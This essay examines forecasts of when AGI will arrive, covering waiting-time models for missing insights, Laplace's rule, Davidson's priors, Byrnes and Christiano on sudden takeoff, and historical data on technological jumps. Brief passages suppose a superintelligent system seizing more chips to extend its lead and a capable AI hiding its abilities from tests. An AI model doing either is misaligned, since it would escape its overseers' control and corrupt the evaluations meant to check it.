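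When John Crox put Epoch's newer figures into Davidson's updated version of the model, the predicted date for AGI was 2030. Alexander considers this a success for the method, because correcting one or two numbers produces a date close to current expectations. Those expectations are also forecasts, though, so matching them doesn't show that the date is correct. AGI arriving around 2030 would support the anchors, but nobody has yet tested whether any of them measures what AGI requires.

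Yudkowsky's record is also mixed. He was right to expect earlier dates, and he identified the parameter that turned out to be most wrong. But he expected a new approach to make calculations like Cotra's irrelevant, and Alexander judged that this had not happened by February 2026. Alexander considers reasoning models a real change, but too small to count as such a shift. Yudkowsky also guessed in 2021 that the exact GPT design would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3, at about the level he expected of GPT-4. Large language models have gone much further than he expected, though this isn't a clean test of his guess because later models also use other methods, such as reinforcement learning.

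### Do Yudkowsky and Soares rely on magic too?

Critics have made the same objection to Yudkowsky. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he and Nate Soares argue for a worldwide halt to the development of superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. In *Yudkowsky and Soares' Book Is Empty*, Davies (2025) complains that they never explain how such an AI would come about. They call humanity's knowledge of how intelligence works "dismal", yet say that superintelligence will "predictably" arrive. Davies reads them as assuming that researchers or the AI itself will magically find the missing piece.

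In the passages he quotes, Yudkowsky and Soares also answer that people do not need to understand intelligence to "grow" (train) a machine that has it. They point out that machines once could not draw, talk or write code, and now can. They think researchers will probably overcome any remaining obstacles, as researchers have before, and that AI systems that are not yet superintelligent may help.

This answer relies on AI researchers' record of overcoming obstacles. Yudkowsky gave a fuller version in 2021, when he argued that AGI will come at some point because human brains show that the problem can be solved and people keep making progress on it. That is a reasonable basis for expecting AGI eventually, even without a design for it, but it doesn't give a date, as he stressed. So Davies is wrong to say that the book offers no argument, but right that this argument can't show whether superintelligence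 is ten years away or fifty. The book says that ten years would be little time to prepare, "even if we're lucky enough to have that long".

In the comments on Davies's essay, Alexander Herwix replied that the book is about what would happen if someone built superintelligence, so it doesn't need to explain how they would build it. Yarrow Bouchard answered that a worldwide halt makes sense only if superintelligence is very likely to come soon. The case for a halt does depend on when superintelligence might come, but it doesn't require that it be very likely soon. If the book is right that superintelligence would kill everyone, even a one-in-ten chance of it within 20 years would be a strong reason to act.

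Davies's own argument about AI also has a weak step. He says AI counts which items appear together and reproduces the most frequent combinations, and that there is no evidence this can lead to innovation. But a language model does not work from a table of counts, and it can produce sentences that appear nowhere in its training data.

### When can a regularity replace an explanation?

Engineers built language models without a theory of intelligence. They ran neural networks on powerful computers and gave the networks an enormous amount of human knowledge, which combines two of the proposals Yudkowsky criticised in 2008. Neither was among the methods he said would eventually work. He had also argued that it is hard to build a flying machine without a concept of aerodynamic lift. But in 1783 the Montgolfier brothers flew a hot-air balloon while wrongly believing that smoke lifted it. They had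 seen repeatedly that a bag held over a fire rises.

AI developers could rely on a similar regularity, since they saw loss fall as they added compute. This is strong evidence against the idea that they had to understand intelligence first. It is weaker evidence against using "magic" as a marker, because they could not tell from falling loss when a model would be able to prove a theorem or run a business.

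Moravec had no complete theory of why computers kept getting faster, but his projection for 2010 was wrong by only two years. He relied on Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. His forecast of human-level AI failed because he had no record of how AI ability depended on computer speed. A forecaster can use a trend to predict the quantity it measures without explaining the trend, but predicting something else also requires evidence that the two move together.

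The trend must also be likely to continue for as long as the forecast requires. In 2001 Ray Kurzweil predicted that a $1,000 computer would match a human brain in 2023 and have ten billion times a brain's computing power by 2049. Yudkowsky objected that human engineers had produced the trend. If machines as capable as those engineers took over the work after 2023, there would be no reason for the trend to continue at the old rate. Making this objection requires some idea of what keeps the trend going, but not a full theory.

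Growth in spending is limited by the size of the economy. Anthropic's spending on compute has been quadrupling every year and has reached an annual rate of almost $40 billion. Four more years at that pace would bring it to about $10 trillion, roughly a third of what the US economy now produces in a year. The trend may well hold for another year, but forecasters who rely on it lasting until the mid-2030s have to explain where the money would come from.

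A trend is also stronger evidence if someone identified it in advance. Yudkowsky points out that, with hindsight, a forecaster can search thousands of graphs and find one that happened to lead to the right result. METR's task lengths do better on this test than most measures, because people were using them to make predictions before the newer results came out. The claim that a missing idea is decades away has no comparable record.

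When no mechanism or regularity is available, a forecaster can still give the step a probability. Suppose she is 90% sure that a company will train a model with 10<sup>30</sup> operations by 2035, and thinks there is a 40% chance that such a model would have general intelligence. Her forecast for AGI by this route is then 36%. If she reported only the 90%, which is based on good measurements, her readers would miss the 40% guess, on which most of the answer depends.

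## How does the number of missing insights change a forecast date?

Anyone who thinks AI still needs new ideas has to estimate when people will have them. The philosopher Karl Popper argued that nobody can predict new knowledge scientifically, because "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". Naimisha Forest's *Can we predict the future course of history?*, which quotes this from a 1957 preface, gives the example of the internet. If someone in 1957 had understood how the internet would work, that understanding would have been existing knowledge, not a future discovery. Popper concluded that nobody can predict the course of history either, since history depends so much on what people know.

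Similarly, a researcher who could fully describe the insight that AGI lacks would already have it. But Popper's argument is about the content of discoveries, not how often they happen. An insurer can estimate how many houses will burn down next year without knowing which ones. People can also know what a discovery has to achieve before they make it. Mathematicians knew in 1859 what a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would have to show, 167 years before Alpöge found one with Claude.

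Another of Popper's arguments is more of a problem for such estimates. He thought people often mistake trends for laws (*Karl Popper*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Astronomers can predict eclipses because the solar system is isolated and repeats itself, but a trend in human history can change when the conditions behind it change. The rate at which AI researchers make discoveries is such a trend. A forecaster can still use it if she states her assumptions about those conditions.

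### A model of the wait

Suppose AGI needs k more insights and arrives with the last of them. Suppose also that insights come at random at a constant average rate of r per year, so a discovery is equally likely in any month, whatever happened before. The average gap between insights is then 1/r years, and the average wait for all k is k/r years.

For random arrivals like these, a gap's standard deviation (a measure of how much it varies) equals its average length, 1/r. When the gaps are independent, the squares of their standard deviations add, so the whole wait has a standard deviation of √k/r. Dividing this by the average wait, k/r, gives 1/√k, so the wait for four insights varies half as much, relative to its average, as the wait for one.

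The chance of still waiting after t years is the chance that fewer than k insights have arrived:

P(wait > t) = e<sup>−rt</sup> × (1 + rt + (rt)<sup>2</sup>/2! + … + (rt)<sup>k−1</sup>/(k−1)!)

If four insights are missing and one arrives every five years on average, then rt is 1 after five years. The formula gives e<sup>−1</sup> × (1 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/6), or about 98%, so the chance that AGI has arrived is about 2%.

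The table compares three cases, each with an average wait of 20 years. Like the model's other numbers, these are invented to show how the model works.

| Insights missing | Average gap | Standard deviation | AGI within 5 years | Wait of over 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 years | 20 years | 22% | 14% |
| 4 | 5 years | 10 years | 2% | 4% |
| 10 | 2 years | 6 years | 0.03% | 0.5% |

Early discoveries and long delays tend to cancel out when many insights are missing. If only one is missing, no other discovery can make up for a long delay, but one early discovery is enough. So someone who thinks AI lacks just one idea should consider both very early and very late dates more likely than someone who thinks it lacks ten.

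The table keeps the average wait the same by changing the rate. If the rate is instead fixed at one insight every five years, the average wait is 5 years for one insight, 20 for four and 50 for ten. More missing insights therefore make the wait longer, but also more predictable relative to its length.

A forecaster could estimate the rate from past progress. In the podcast episode *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who have both studied trends in AI, suggest comparing how many core capabilities AI still needs with how many it has gained in the past 10 or 15 years. But the number gained would be small, so the estimated rate would be very uncertain. If AI gained three in 15 years, the true average could plausibly be anything from one every two years to one every 24 years.

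### Changing the assumptions

Nobody knows how many insights are missing. Suppose insights arrive at an average rate of one every five years, and a forecaster thinks AI is equally likely to lack one insight or seven. Her average forecast is 20 years, the same as if she knew that four were missing. But the chance of AGI within five years rises from 2% to 32%, and the chance of waiting over 40 years rises from 4% to 16%. About 70% of the variance in her forecast comes from not knowing the number of missing insights, and the rest comes from the random timing of their discovery.

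Not knowing the rate has a similar effect. Suppose four insights are missing, and the average gap is equally likely to be two years or eight. The chances at the two ends become 12% and 13%. The wait is no longer predictable because the gaps are no longer independent. If research is slower than the forecaster expects, it is slower for all four insights. The 1/√k rule describes only the random variation in individual discoveries, and a larger number of missing insights doesn't average out a mistake about the rate.

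A growing field should make discoveries more often, which mainly makes long waits less likely. If one insight is missing and the rate starts at one discovery every 20 years, the chance of finding it within five years is 22% if the rate stays constant and 30% if it doubles every five years. The chance of waiting more than 20 years falls from 37% to under 1%.

However, researchers usually make the easy discoveries first. In Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander argues that this roughly cancels the growth of most fields and keeps the time between advances about constant. He expects AI to advance faster because the number of AI researchers has grown so quickly and AI will soon contribute as well. His list of landmarks has a 43-year gap between multi-layer networks in 1967 and modern deep learning in 2010, followed by gaps of seven, five and two years. This may show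 that discoveries are speeding up, but people also tend to remember more of the recent ones.

AI that helps with research would raise the rate of discovery later rather than now. If it tripled the rate from year five onwards, a forecaster who thinks one idea is missing should still give a 22% chance of finding it in the first five years. Her average wait would fall from 20 years to about 10, and the chance of waiting over 40 years would fall from 14% to 0.4%. This assumes that AI speeds up the discovery of ideas as much as it speeds up coding and experiments, which may be wrong if AI lacks good judgement.

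Whether insights must be found one after another can matter as much as how many are missing. If each of four insights takes five years on average and builds on the one before, all four take an average of 20 years. If four separate teams can look for them at the same time, the average wait for the last one is 5 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4), or a little over 10 years. But this requires four times as many people at the start. If the same researchers split up among the four problems and move to the remaining ones as each is solved, they still need an average of 20 years.

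Finally, there may be no missing insights. AGI would then depend only on engineering and compute, which could still take years. Suppose a forecaster thinks the engineering will take four years and sees a 55% chance that nothing else is necessary. Otherwise, four insights must come first, which together take 20 years on average. Her median forecast is four years. If she lowers the 55% to 45%, her median rises to over 12 years, although her average only rises from 13 to 15. Someone near even odds, as Hassabis was in April, could therefore move their median date a lot after a small change of mind. Giving both scenarios and their probabilities would be more informative than giving only the median.

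### What years without a discovery teach

If exactly one insight is missing and the rate is known, ten years without finding it don't change the average remaining wait, which is still 20 years. Similarly, a coin that has landed tails ten times is no more likely to land heads on the next flip.

When four insights are missing, the forecast depends on whether the forecaster can tell when one has been found. Suppose she knows the rate at which researchers find them but can't tell which published ideas are among the four. After ten years without AGI, the average remaining wait has fallen from 20 years to about 12, because researchers have probably found some of the four.

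But suppose she can recognise the insights, has seen none in ten years, and initially thought average gaps of two and eight years were equally likely. Ten years without an insight would be very unlikely if the average gap were two years, so she should now be about 98% sure that it is eight. Her expected remaining wait has risen from 20 years to 31. A long period without AGI can therefore make a forecast earlier or later, depending on whether researchers seem to be finding the insights.

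### Laplace's rule

Some forecasters don't count insights and instead use only the length of time that people have tried and failed to build AGI. They usually start from a rule by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. He imagined someone who knows only that the sun has risen on each of the past N days. She assumes that the sun has the same unknown chance of failing to rise each day, and before seeing any sunrises, she treats every value of that chance from 0 to 1 as equally likely (a uniform prior). Laplace proved that after N sunrises, she should assign a probability of 1/(N + 2) to the sun not rising the next day.

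People have failed to build AGI for 70 years, counting from the 1956 workshop. The rule gives a 71/72 chance that they will fail again next year, then 72/73 for the year after, and so on up to 80/81 for the tenth year. Multiplying these ten fractions gives 71/81, so the chance of failing in all ten years is about 88%, and the chance of AGI within ten years is about 12%.

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, did the same calculation with 64 years of failure and got a 20% chance of AGI by 2036. But he thought the rule was seriously flawed because it gives a 50% chance of success in the first year of trying. In 1956, it would have given a 91% chance of AGI by 1966. In *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession*, he added that in 2003 it would have given a 50% chance that the Gherkin, a newly finished London skyscraper, would collapse within a year.

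The answer also depends on the unit of time. If someone in 1956 had counted months instead of years, the rule would have given AGI a 92% chance in the first year, rather than 50%. Sevilla and Erdil (2022) proposed a correction in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*. After n years without success, their version gives a chance of m/(n + m) for the next m years, whatever the unit. For AGI, after 70 years without success, the chance for the next 10 years is 10/80, or 12.5%. This is close to the result from counting years with the original rule, because the unit makes little difference after such a long record.

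Alexander gets much earlier dates from the same formula by changing the event and the starting point. He asks when someone will next have an idea as important as the transformer, which is nine years old. By Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that whatever has lasted n years will last about n more, he expects a wait of about nine years, with a 25% chance (3/12) of three years or less. For an idea as big as deep learning, which he counts as 16 years old, the wait is 16 years, with a 25% chance of about five or less. The next big idea may not be the one AGI needs, though, and if only one in four is, the wait is about four times as long.

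### Semi-informative priors

Davidson kept Laplace's method but replaced its assumption about the first year. He looked at comparable projects, such as ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build, and chose a first-year chance of success between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. At 1 in 300, the chance of success in the next year after N years of failure is 1/(300 + N). After 70 years of failure, the chance of success within the next ten years is 2.6%, compared with 12% under Laplace's assumption.

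He also tried measuring effort in other ways, since time alone doesn't advance research. He counted each percentage increase in total researcher-years, or in the compute used for the largest AI systems, as another attempt. Both were growing quickly, so the years to 2036 would contain unusually many attempts. His central estimate for AGI by 2036 was 4% if he counted years, 8% if he counted researchers' work and 15% if he counted compute. Combining these, and allowing for the possibility that AGI is impossible, he settled on 8%, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%.

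Davidson found that the failure to build AGI so far is only weak evidence against building it soon. In his model, putting the chance of AGI by 2036 much below 5% depends mostly on assuming that, before anyone had tried, AGI already seemed likely to take hundreds or thousands of years. People who cite decades of failure as a reason for very late dates are therefore relying mainly on that initial assumption.

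A commenter on *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* objected that the "first trial" has no clear meaning or sensible probability, and called the method "useless". Davidson had argued that the trials are just a convenient way to describe beliefs about how much total effort AGI needs, so nobody has to take them literally. This answers the technical objection, but the first-year chance is still a guess, and it affects the result more than any other input.

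The more serious limitation is that the method leaves out most of what people know about AI. Davidson designed it for someone who went into isolation in 1956 and has since heard only how much effort went into AI and that AGI doesn't exist yet. That person would count 1957 and 2026 as equal failures, although AI can now write most of a leading company's code. Laplace's rule also treats AGI as a single step, so completing part of the work doesn't raise the forecast probability. Davidson tested versions with several steps, but their forecasts for 2036 were similar because none included an assumption about how many steps researchers had already completed.

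Davidson intended his result as a starting point for other evidence, and strong evidence can easily outweigh it. If today's AI systems are ten times as likely to exist in a world where AGI is less than ten years away as in one where it isn't, Bayes' rule raises the 12% to about 58%. The ratio of ten is made up, but a forecaster who stops at 12% is in effect assuming that today's systems are equally likely in both worlds, which is much harder to defend.

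### Would another approach come within ten years?

In the comments on Byrnes's *Foom & Doom 1*, readers argued about how soon something would replace language models if they stopped improving. One wrote that the success of language models is the only reason people expect AGI very soon. Neuroscience is an old field and hasn't found the brain's main algorithm, so this reader saw no compelling reason to expect a much better approach within five or ten years. In this reader's view, if language models failed, their earlier successes would not mean that AGI was one simple insight away.

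Another reader answered that compute has only recently become cheap enough. Performing 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations, a rough figure for a human brain over a lifetime, cost about $200,000 in 2025 and might cost $30,000 in 2030. If AGI becomes possible around the time researchers can afford many experiments of that size, it should become possible around now. This reader thought cheap compute and growing investment could not by themselves justify more than about a 25% chance of AGI within ten years.

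The discussion then turned to why the right amount of compute should be one lifetime's rather than something closer to all of evolution's. The defender of the argument gave both some weight, but gave evolution less because it seems so inefficient. The sceptic replied that evolution also had far more data than one lifetime provides. The sceptic also worried that people had got used to expecting AGI within a decade and would go on expecting it even if progress stopped. The defender put the chance of AGI in the next decade at about 20% if progress did stop, and by the end it was no longer clear that the two disagreed.

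The argument from cheap compute is useful mainly because it explains why past failures may be weak evidence. Researchers who could never afford to test an idea at the necessary scale did not really show that it was hard to find. But large companies have been able to afford tests at that scale since about 2020, so the main change is that small groups now can too.

In the waiting-time model, a 20% chance of finding a single missing idea within ten years corresponds to an average wait of about 45 years. If four ideas were missing and the average wait to find all four was still 45 years, the chance would be about 1%. A forecaster who gives a 20% chance that something will replace language models within ten years must therefore believe either that very little is missing or that the ideas will come much faster.

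Byrnes expects the next approach in "probably 5 to 25 years", though he stresses that nobody knows. If it requires one idea that has the same chance of arriving each year until it comes, then whatever that yearly chance is, the probability that it arrives in that range is at most about 54%. His "probably" is easier to justify if he can see intermediate steps. He does say his lower limit reflects where researchers are now and how fast they have been progressing.

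Alexander expects a much shorter delay. Companies have little reason to risk a new approach while language models keep improving, so the rate of discovery could rise once the improvement stops. He thinks companies would then spend a few months trying the proposals they already have. That is plausible if one of those proposals is right and has only lacked a large-scale test, but if nobody has had the right idea yet, extra money can't guarantee that someone soon will.

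### Rutherford and Szilard

In September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, said in a speech that anyone who expected to get power from transforming atoms was talking "moonshine". He had good reason to say so, because physicists transformed atoms by firing particles at them, and nearly all of these missed, so the experiments used far more energy than they released.

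Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist living in London, read about the speech in *The Times*. By his later account, he was crossing a street soon afterwards when he thought of a way around the problem. If a nucleus that absorbed one neutron released two, those two could set off two more nuclei, then four, then eight. After 80 rounds, the reaction would involve about 10<sup>24</sup> nuclei, without anyone having to fire more particles.

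Rutherford, the leading expert, dismissed nuclear power shortly before someone had the idea that made it possible. He was right about the methods he knew, but could infer little from them about any others. This is a good reason to put little weight on an AI researcher's confidence that no breakthrough is coming.

But the story is unusual. People retell it because the idea came so soon after the speech, and they forget the many times an expert called something impossible and no breakthrough followed. Byrnes cites the nuclear chain reaction as a possible example of a sudden breakthrough, but admits that it could not have come much earlier because it depended on advances in physics. James Chadwick had discovered the neutron only in 1932.

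Szilard patented the chain reaction without knowing of any element that would sustain one. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found the evidence for nuclear fission in uranium at the end of 1938, and the first reactor ran in December 1942, nine years after Rutherford's speech. In terms of the model, at least two discoveries were missing in 1933, and several years of engineering had to follow them.

Szilard also knew exactly what he was looking for, an element that gave off more neutrons than it absorbed. As Popper would have expected, he could not predict which element it would be, but he could test them one by one. AI researchers can list what their systems do badly, but they have no comparably exact test for the idea that would fix those weaknesses.

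## Would one missing insight make progress sudden?

Szilard thought of the chain reaction in 1933, but nine years passed before the first reactor ran. So an insight can be essential to a technology without making progress sudden. The argument that a missing idea would make AI arrive abruptly has four steps:

1. AI lacks one important idea.
2. Adding the idea would make AI far more capable.
3. The gain would come all at once.
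4. Few people would see it coming.

Each step could fail even if the earlier ones hold. The first aircraft needed crucial ideas but was hardly useful. A large gain might take years of building bigger systems. A gain can also come all at once without surprising anyone, as when a bridge opens after years of construction. A forecaster who gives each of the four steps a 70% chance if the earlier ones hold should give the whole argument only a 24% chance.

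### Byrnes's forecast

Byrnes accepts all four steps. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he guesses that an AI using the brain's undiscovered algorithm could reach human level on something like a single gaming graphics card. It would need less than a thousandth of the compute used to train language models in 2022. He thinks it would then take at most 30 person-years of research to get from the first impressive results to superintelligence. By his account, *AI 2027*, a scenario based on language models, allows millions of person-years for the same progress. He expects the change to take two years at most, and perhaps less than a week if a single training run is enough.

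This forecast doesn't depend on AI improving itself. Byrnes thinks language models became useful quickly because they imitate human writing, but that imitation makes it hard for them to go far beyond what people know. A brain-like system would have to work things out for itself, as DeepMind's AlphaZero did with board games. Getting such a program to the level of a skilled human takes a lot of work. Going well past that level takes little more, so most of the research would happen while the system still looked useless.

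Language models would also make early versions of a new approach easier to ignore. They can already do a great deal, and a new approach attracts little money or attention until it can do something they can't. Its developers would need so little compute that they wouldn't have to sell a product to pay for more. Byrnes therefore expects superintelligence to appear before anyone has released a weaker system of the same kind.

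Byrnes challenges people who expect slower progress to name a bottleneck that would let the new approach do impressive things but keep it short of superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of work. Evidence about brains suggests two candidates: the specialised signals that guide what the cortex learns, and the years of upbringing a child needs. Byrnes replies that once people understand the brain's algorithm in outline, they could get the details from about 100,000 neuroscience papers. That would help with signals neuroscientists already understand, but developers might still spend years finding substitutes for the rest.

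Byrnes's claim that one project would get far ahead is less secure. He estimates that tens of thousands of groups could afford to train such a system once they knew how. Cheap training would help a small team go first, but it would also help everyone else copy the method, and Hanson had argued that shared ideas keep rivals close together. Byrnes thinks the first superintelligent system could extend its lead by using it to seize more chips. That would work only if the lead lasted longer than others need to learn the method and train their own systems, which he thinks might take a couple of weeks.

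### Would a weaker version come first?

In 2021, Yudkowsky debated Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, about whether AI progress would be sudden. Scott Alexander summarises their exchange in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. Christiano mainly argued that anyone who can build something impressive this year could probably have built a slightly worse version last year. That version would still be valuable, so it would attract money and researchers. By the time AI could transform the world, many companies would already have made the easy improvements, and none of them could make a huge advance alone.

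Christiano used this to predict that world output will double over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. World output now takes about 25 years to double, and doubling in four years requires average growth of 19% a year. He gave about a one-in-three chance that progress would be faster.

Yudkowsky objected that an AI with 19 of 20 crucial insights might achieve much less than 95% of what the finished system could do. He compared this to nuclear chain reactions in two reactors that might look almost identical to someone inspecting the parts. If each neutron in the first reactor leads to an average of 0.999 new ones, the reaction dies out, and after 10,000 rounds only about 1/22,000 of the original number remain. If each neutron in the second leads to an average of 1.001, the number grows about 22,000-fold over the same number of rounds.

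Their main example was the difference between chimpanzees and humans. Alexander notes that the number of neurons roughly quadrupled from rhesus monkeys to chimpanzees and from chimpanzees to humans, but only the second increase led to spaceflight. Christiano replied that evolution had not been selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so it could leave an easy improvement unused for millions of years. AI companies are trying to make their systems useful, so they should find such improvements early. Alexander compares chimpanzees to a company that makes brilliant products but has no sales department. Adding one would make its sales jump, but few companies forget to set one up.

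This is a good reason not to rely on the chimpanzee comparison, but it assumes developers know where to look. Yudkowsky pointed out that large industries can spend heavily in areas related to an important idea without working on the idea itself. When the Wright brothers built their aircraft, the world was spending a great deal on transport and very little on powered flight.

Language models have so far developed much as Christiano described. GPT-3 was too unreliable for most jobs, but it was good enough to attract money for better models. Byrnes could accept this and still expect a different approach to be useless until it was nearly finished. But if evolution built the brain from separately useful parts, as one of his readers argued, an AI with only some of those parts should also be able to do something. Investors might still overlook it, because a system that learned about as well as a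 mouse would compete poorly with chatbots, even though it would be a remarkable discovery.

### Simple inventions that came late

Besides wheels on suitcases, Byrnes's examples of late inventions include Bitcoin and the torpedo bat, a baseball bat with its thickest part closer to the hands. The torpedo bat became popular in 2025, although professional teams had long had strong reasons to want better bats and nothing obvious prevented them from making this one decades earlier.

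These are good examples of simple ideas that clever people missed, but they are much weaker evidence that such an idea has a large effect immediately. A torpedo bat, for example, is only somewhat better than an ordinary bat. Yudkowsky also cited Bitcoin, arguing that no currency with 95% of its ideas had handled 10% as many transactions a year earlier. But Bitcoin started small. It began operating in January 2009, and a coin was not worth a dollar until 2011, so anyone paying attention had years to watch it grow.

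### The "one algorithm" argument

AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* examines the argument that progress would be sudden if intelligence is simple. People may then discover it in very few steps, perhaps only one. If intelligence is also valuable, each step should bring a large gain.

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, found this argument weak. People have invented many simple things, and large jumps in technology are rare, so simple inventions can't usually cause them. The group said it would change its mind if it found both a strong reason to think intelligence is unusually simple, even compared with other inventions, and evidence that very simple inventions tend to cause jumps. Byrnes's argument about the cortex might provide that reason, but his examples of late inventions don't show that very simple inventions tend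 to cause jumps.

### How often does technology jump?

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, expanded until 2020) collected historical data on 38 trends in about 21 areas to find out how rare jumps are. For each new record, the researchers calculated how many years the advance would have taken at the earlier rate and subtracted the years it actually took. If a measure had been rising by 2 units a year and then rose by 200 units in five years, the jump was 100 minus 5, or 95 years. They called a jump large if it was at least 100 years, and robust if the earlier trend was clear enough to show that the new record broke it.

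Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, reports that ten events caused large, robust jumps:

| Event | Size of jump in years | What was unusual |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | over 1,000 | It began a short burst of pyramid building |
| *Great Eastern* steamship, 1858 | about 400 | Its designer was extremely ambitious, and it lost money |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | 2,085 | Messages no longer had to travel by ship |
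| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | 1,335 | The first cable had failed after about a month |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | 227 | It sacrificed accuracy and payload for range |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | 351 | Aircraft could at last fly far enough |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | over 100 | Engineers used a new theory of bridge design |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | about 7,000 | They used a new source of energy |
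| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | about 500 | Only a very fast missile can cross an ocean |
| A new superconductor, 1987 | 140 | It came from a new class of materials |

Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32%, contained at least one such jump. On average these jumps supplied 14% of a trend's total progress. But AI Impacts mostly chose cases that looked likely to contain jumps, so the share among all technologies is probably lower. Nuño Sempere surveyed 50 technologies less thoroughly in *a prior for technological discontinuities* and found 12 with big jumps. He guessed that about four of the 50, or 8%, would meet AI Impacts' standard, and thought even this might be too high.

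*Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* gives two explanations for sudden jumps in technology. One is that few people have been working on the problem, so a small team can make several breakthroughs in quick succession. The other is that the technology doesn't work at all until every part is in place. The Wright brothers benefited from both, while nuclear weapons are mainly an example of the second. Guns followed the more usual pattern of gradual progress. Early ones were worse than crossbows in some ways, and they improved through many separate inventions.

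A jump on one measure may be much smaller on another. The first transatlantic telegraph took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship would have been faster for a message of more than about 1,400 words. Nuclear weapons released thousands of times more energy per kilogram than earlier explosives, but it isn't clear that they were cheaper for the same destruction. Grace found that trends tracking a single feature of a product, such as a ship's size, had an average of 4.6 jumps, including smaller and less certain ones, compared with 0.7 for other trends. A new AI method might therefore break a record on one test without a similar jump in useful work per dollar.

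Neither of the two AI trends in the study, the strength of chess programs from 1984 to 2018 and image recognition, contained a jump of more than ten years. In image recognition, AlexNet was only a few years ahead of the earlier trend, although it persuaded much of the field to adopt neural networks. It is an example of an important idea that did not produce a large jump, but the record before it covered only two years of competition.

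The study has two relevant gaps. First, AI Impacts left out cases in which a measure rises from zero for the first time, which is how some people imagine general intelligence arriving. It argues that an important new invention should also cause a jump on some older, broader measure, as aircraft did in transatlantic travel. This is reasonable because AGI would compete with people and existing software for work that already has a price. The second gap is more serious. Grace lists as an open question whether jumps come from insights more often than from steady work on known methods, so the study doesn't test the main step in Byrnes's argument.

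Its superconductors come closest to doing so. These materials conduct electricity without resistance, but only below a certain temperature. The highest known such temperature had risen slowly since 1911, and physicists understood a 1957 theory to rule out superconductivity much above 30 kelvin. In 1986 researchers found a ceramic that worked at about 30 kelvin, and in 1987 a related one worked above 90. So a weaker version came first, as Christiano would expect, but only about a year earlier. A year's warning might not help people planning for AI much more than no warning.

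### How spare compute changes the effect

Whether an insight leads to gradual progress depends partly on whether researchers find it before or after they have enough hardware to use it. For example, the right algorithm might need 10<sup>22</sup> operations to reach human level. If researchers discovered it when they could afford only 10<sup>18</sup>, and the affordable amount doubled every six months, it would take almost seven years before they could afford enough. Meanwhile, they could build better systems each year, and other people could watch the trend.

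If training a system with the missing insight took 10<sup>22</sup> operations, and researchers discovered the insight when a company could afford 10<sup>26</sup>, the company could train 10,000 such systems as soon as the code worked, or give one system 10,000 times as much compute. According to AI Impacts, finding an undiscovered algorithm might cause a jump, but if deep learning is already the right algorithm and needs only more hardware, progress should usually be gradual. So two people could agree that intelligence has a simple core but disagree about whether progress will be sudden, because one thinks researchers have already found that core.

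The first transatlantic flight shows how gradual progress can have a sudden effect once a barrier is removed. In 1903 the Wright brothers' aircraft flew at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the average speed of the fastest ocean liners in 1909. If it could have crossed the Atlantic, it would have reached that speed only about six years before ships did. But it could fly only a few hundred feet. By the time aircraft could cross the ocean in 1919, they were about four times as fast as the record-holding liner, so the transatlantic speed record gained 16 years of aircraft improvements in one day. Gains from cheaper chips could accumulate in the same way while AI researchers lacked the idea that would let them use those chips well.

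Byrnes expects an extreme case of this, because he thinks the world's chips could run hundreds of millions of human-level AIs. However, AI Impacts argues that making many copies can magnify a jump but cannot create one. A company can install a better music player on millions of computers, but most of them already have a player that is nearly as good. Similarly, many of today's AI chips already run capable language models. Replacing those models on every chip would cause a large jump only if the new system were much better than they are, not just clever for its size.

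Spare compute can also shorten the warning that researchers get from small experiments. The transformer's advantage grew with compute, so a similar idea might look ordinary in a small test. When compute is scarce, researchers have to scale up slowly and can see the advantage growing, but a company with a large data centre could go from the small test to an enormous training run within months.

### What would people see beforehand?

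If Christiano is right, weak systems of the new kind should earn money and attract investment for several years before they become decisive. World output should also double over four years before it doubles in one. If it were to double during 2030, the four-year doubling would have to begin by the start of 2026, but the world economy is still growing by only a few per cent a year. So anyone who expects AI to transform the economy that soon expects faster change than Christiano's main prediction allows, whether or not they think an insight is missing.

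Yudkowsky doubted that economic output would give much warning in any case, because regulators could keep a working technology off the market for years and a sufficiently capable AI might hide its abilities. These are reasons to test what systems can do as well as track the revenue they generate, although hidden abilities would make the tests less reliable too.

If Byrnes is right, there would be almost no advance signs of AGI in the economy. The signs would be in research papers, such as a small system that learned many unrelated skills without imitating people, or a theory of the cortex that worked as a program. A period without signs is therefore evidence against a gradual arrival but not against a sudden one. For example, a forecaster might give a new approach a 4% chance of reaching AGI within two years with visible progress first, and a 1% chance of doing so without warning. If she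 then looks for signs that would appear in 90% of the gradual cases and finds none, her total should fall from 5% to about 1.5%. The sudden route now makes up about 70% of that total, up from 20%, only because the gradual route has become less likely.

People can sometimes predict a jump even when there is no sign of it in the past record. An unpowered missile has to start at a very high speed to cross an ocean, and rockets were improving faster than aircraft. Grace notes that someone who followed both trends could have predicted that the time needed to deliver a weapon across the Atlantic would suddenly fall. That person would have known exactly how far a missile had to fly. Nobody knows the corresponding threshold for a new kind of AI, so a forecaster could follow the right trend and still not know how close the jump was.

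## Should ignorance make forecasts more or less confident?

Someone can be confident that AGI is possible without being confident about how to build it or when it will arrive. In 1900 engineers knew that heavier-than-air flight was possible because birds did it, but they disagreed about design questions such as how to shape the wings and how to steer, and they had no good way to predict the date. Similarly, human brains are strong evidence that general intelligence is possible, but researchers disagree about how to build it, and their predicted dates differ by decades.

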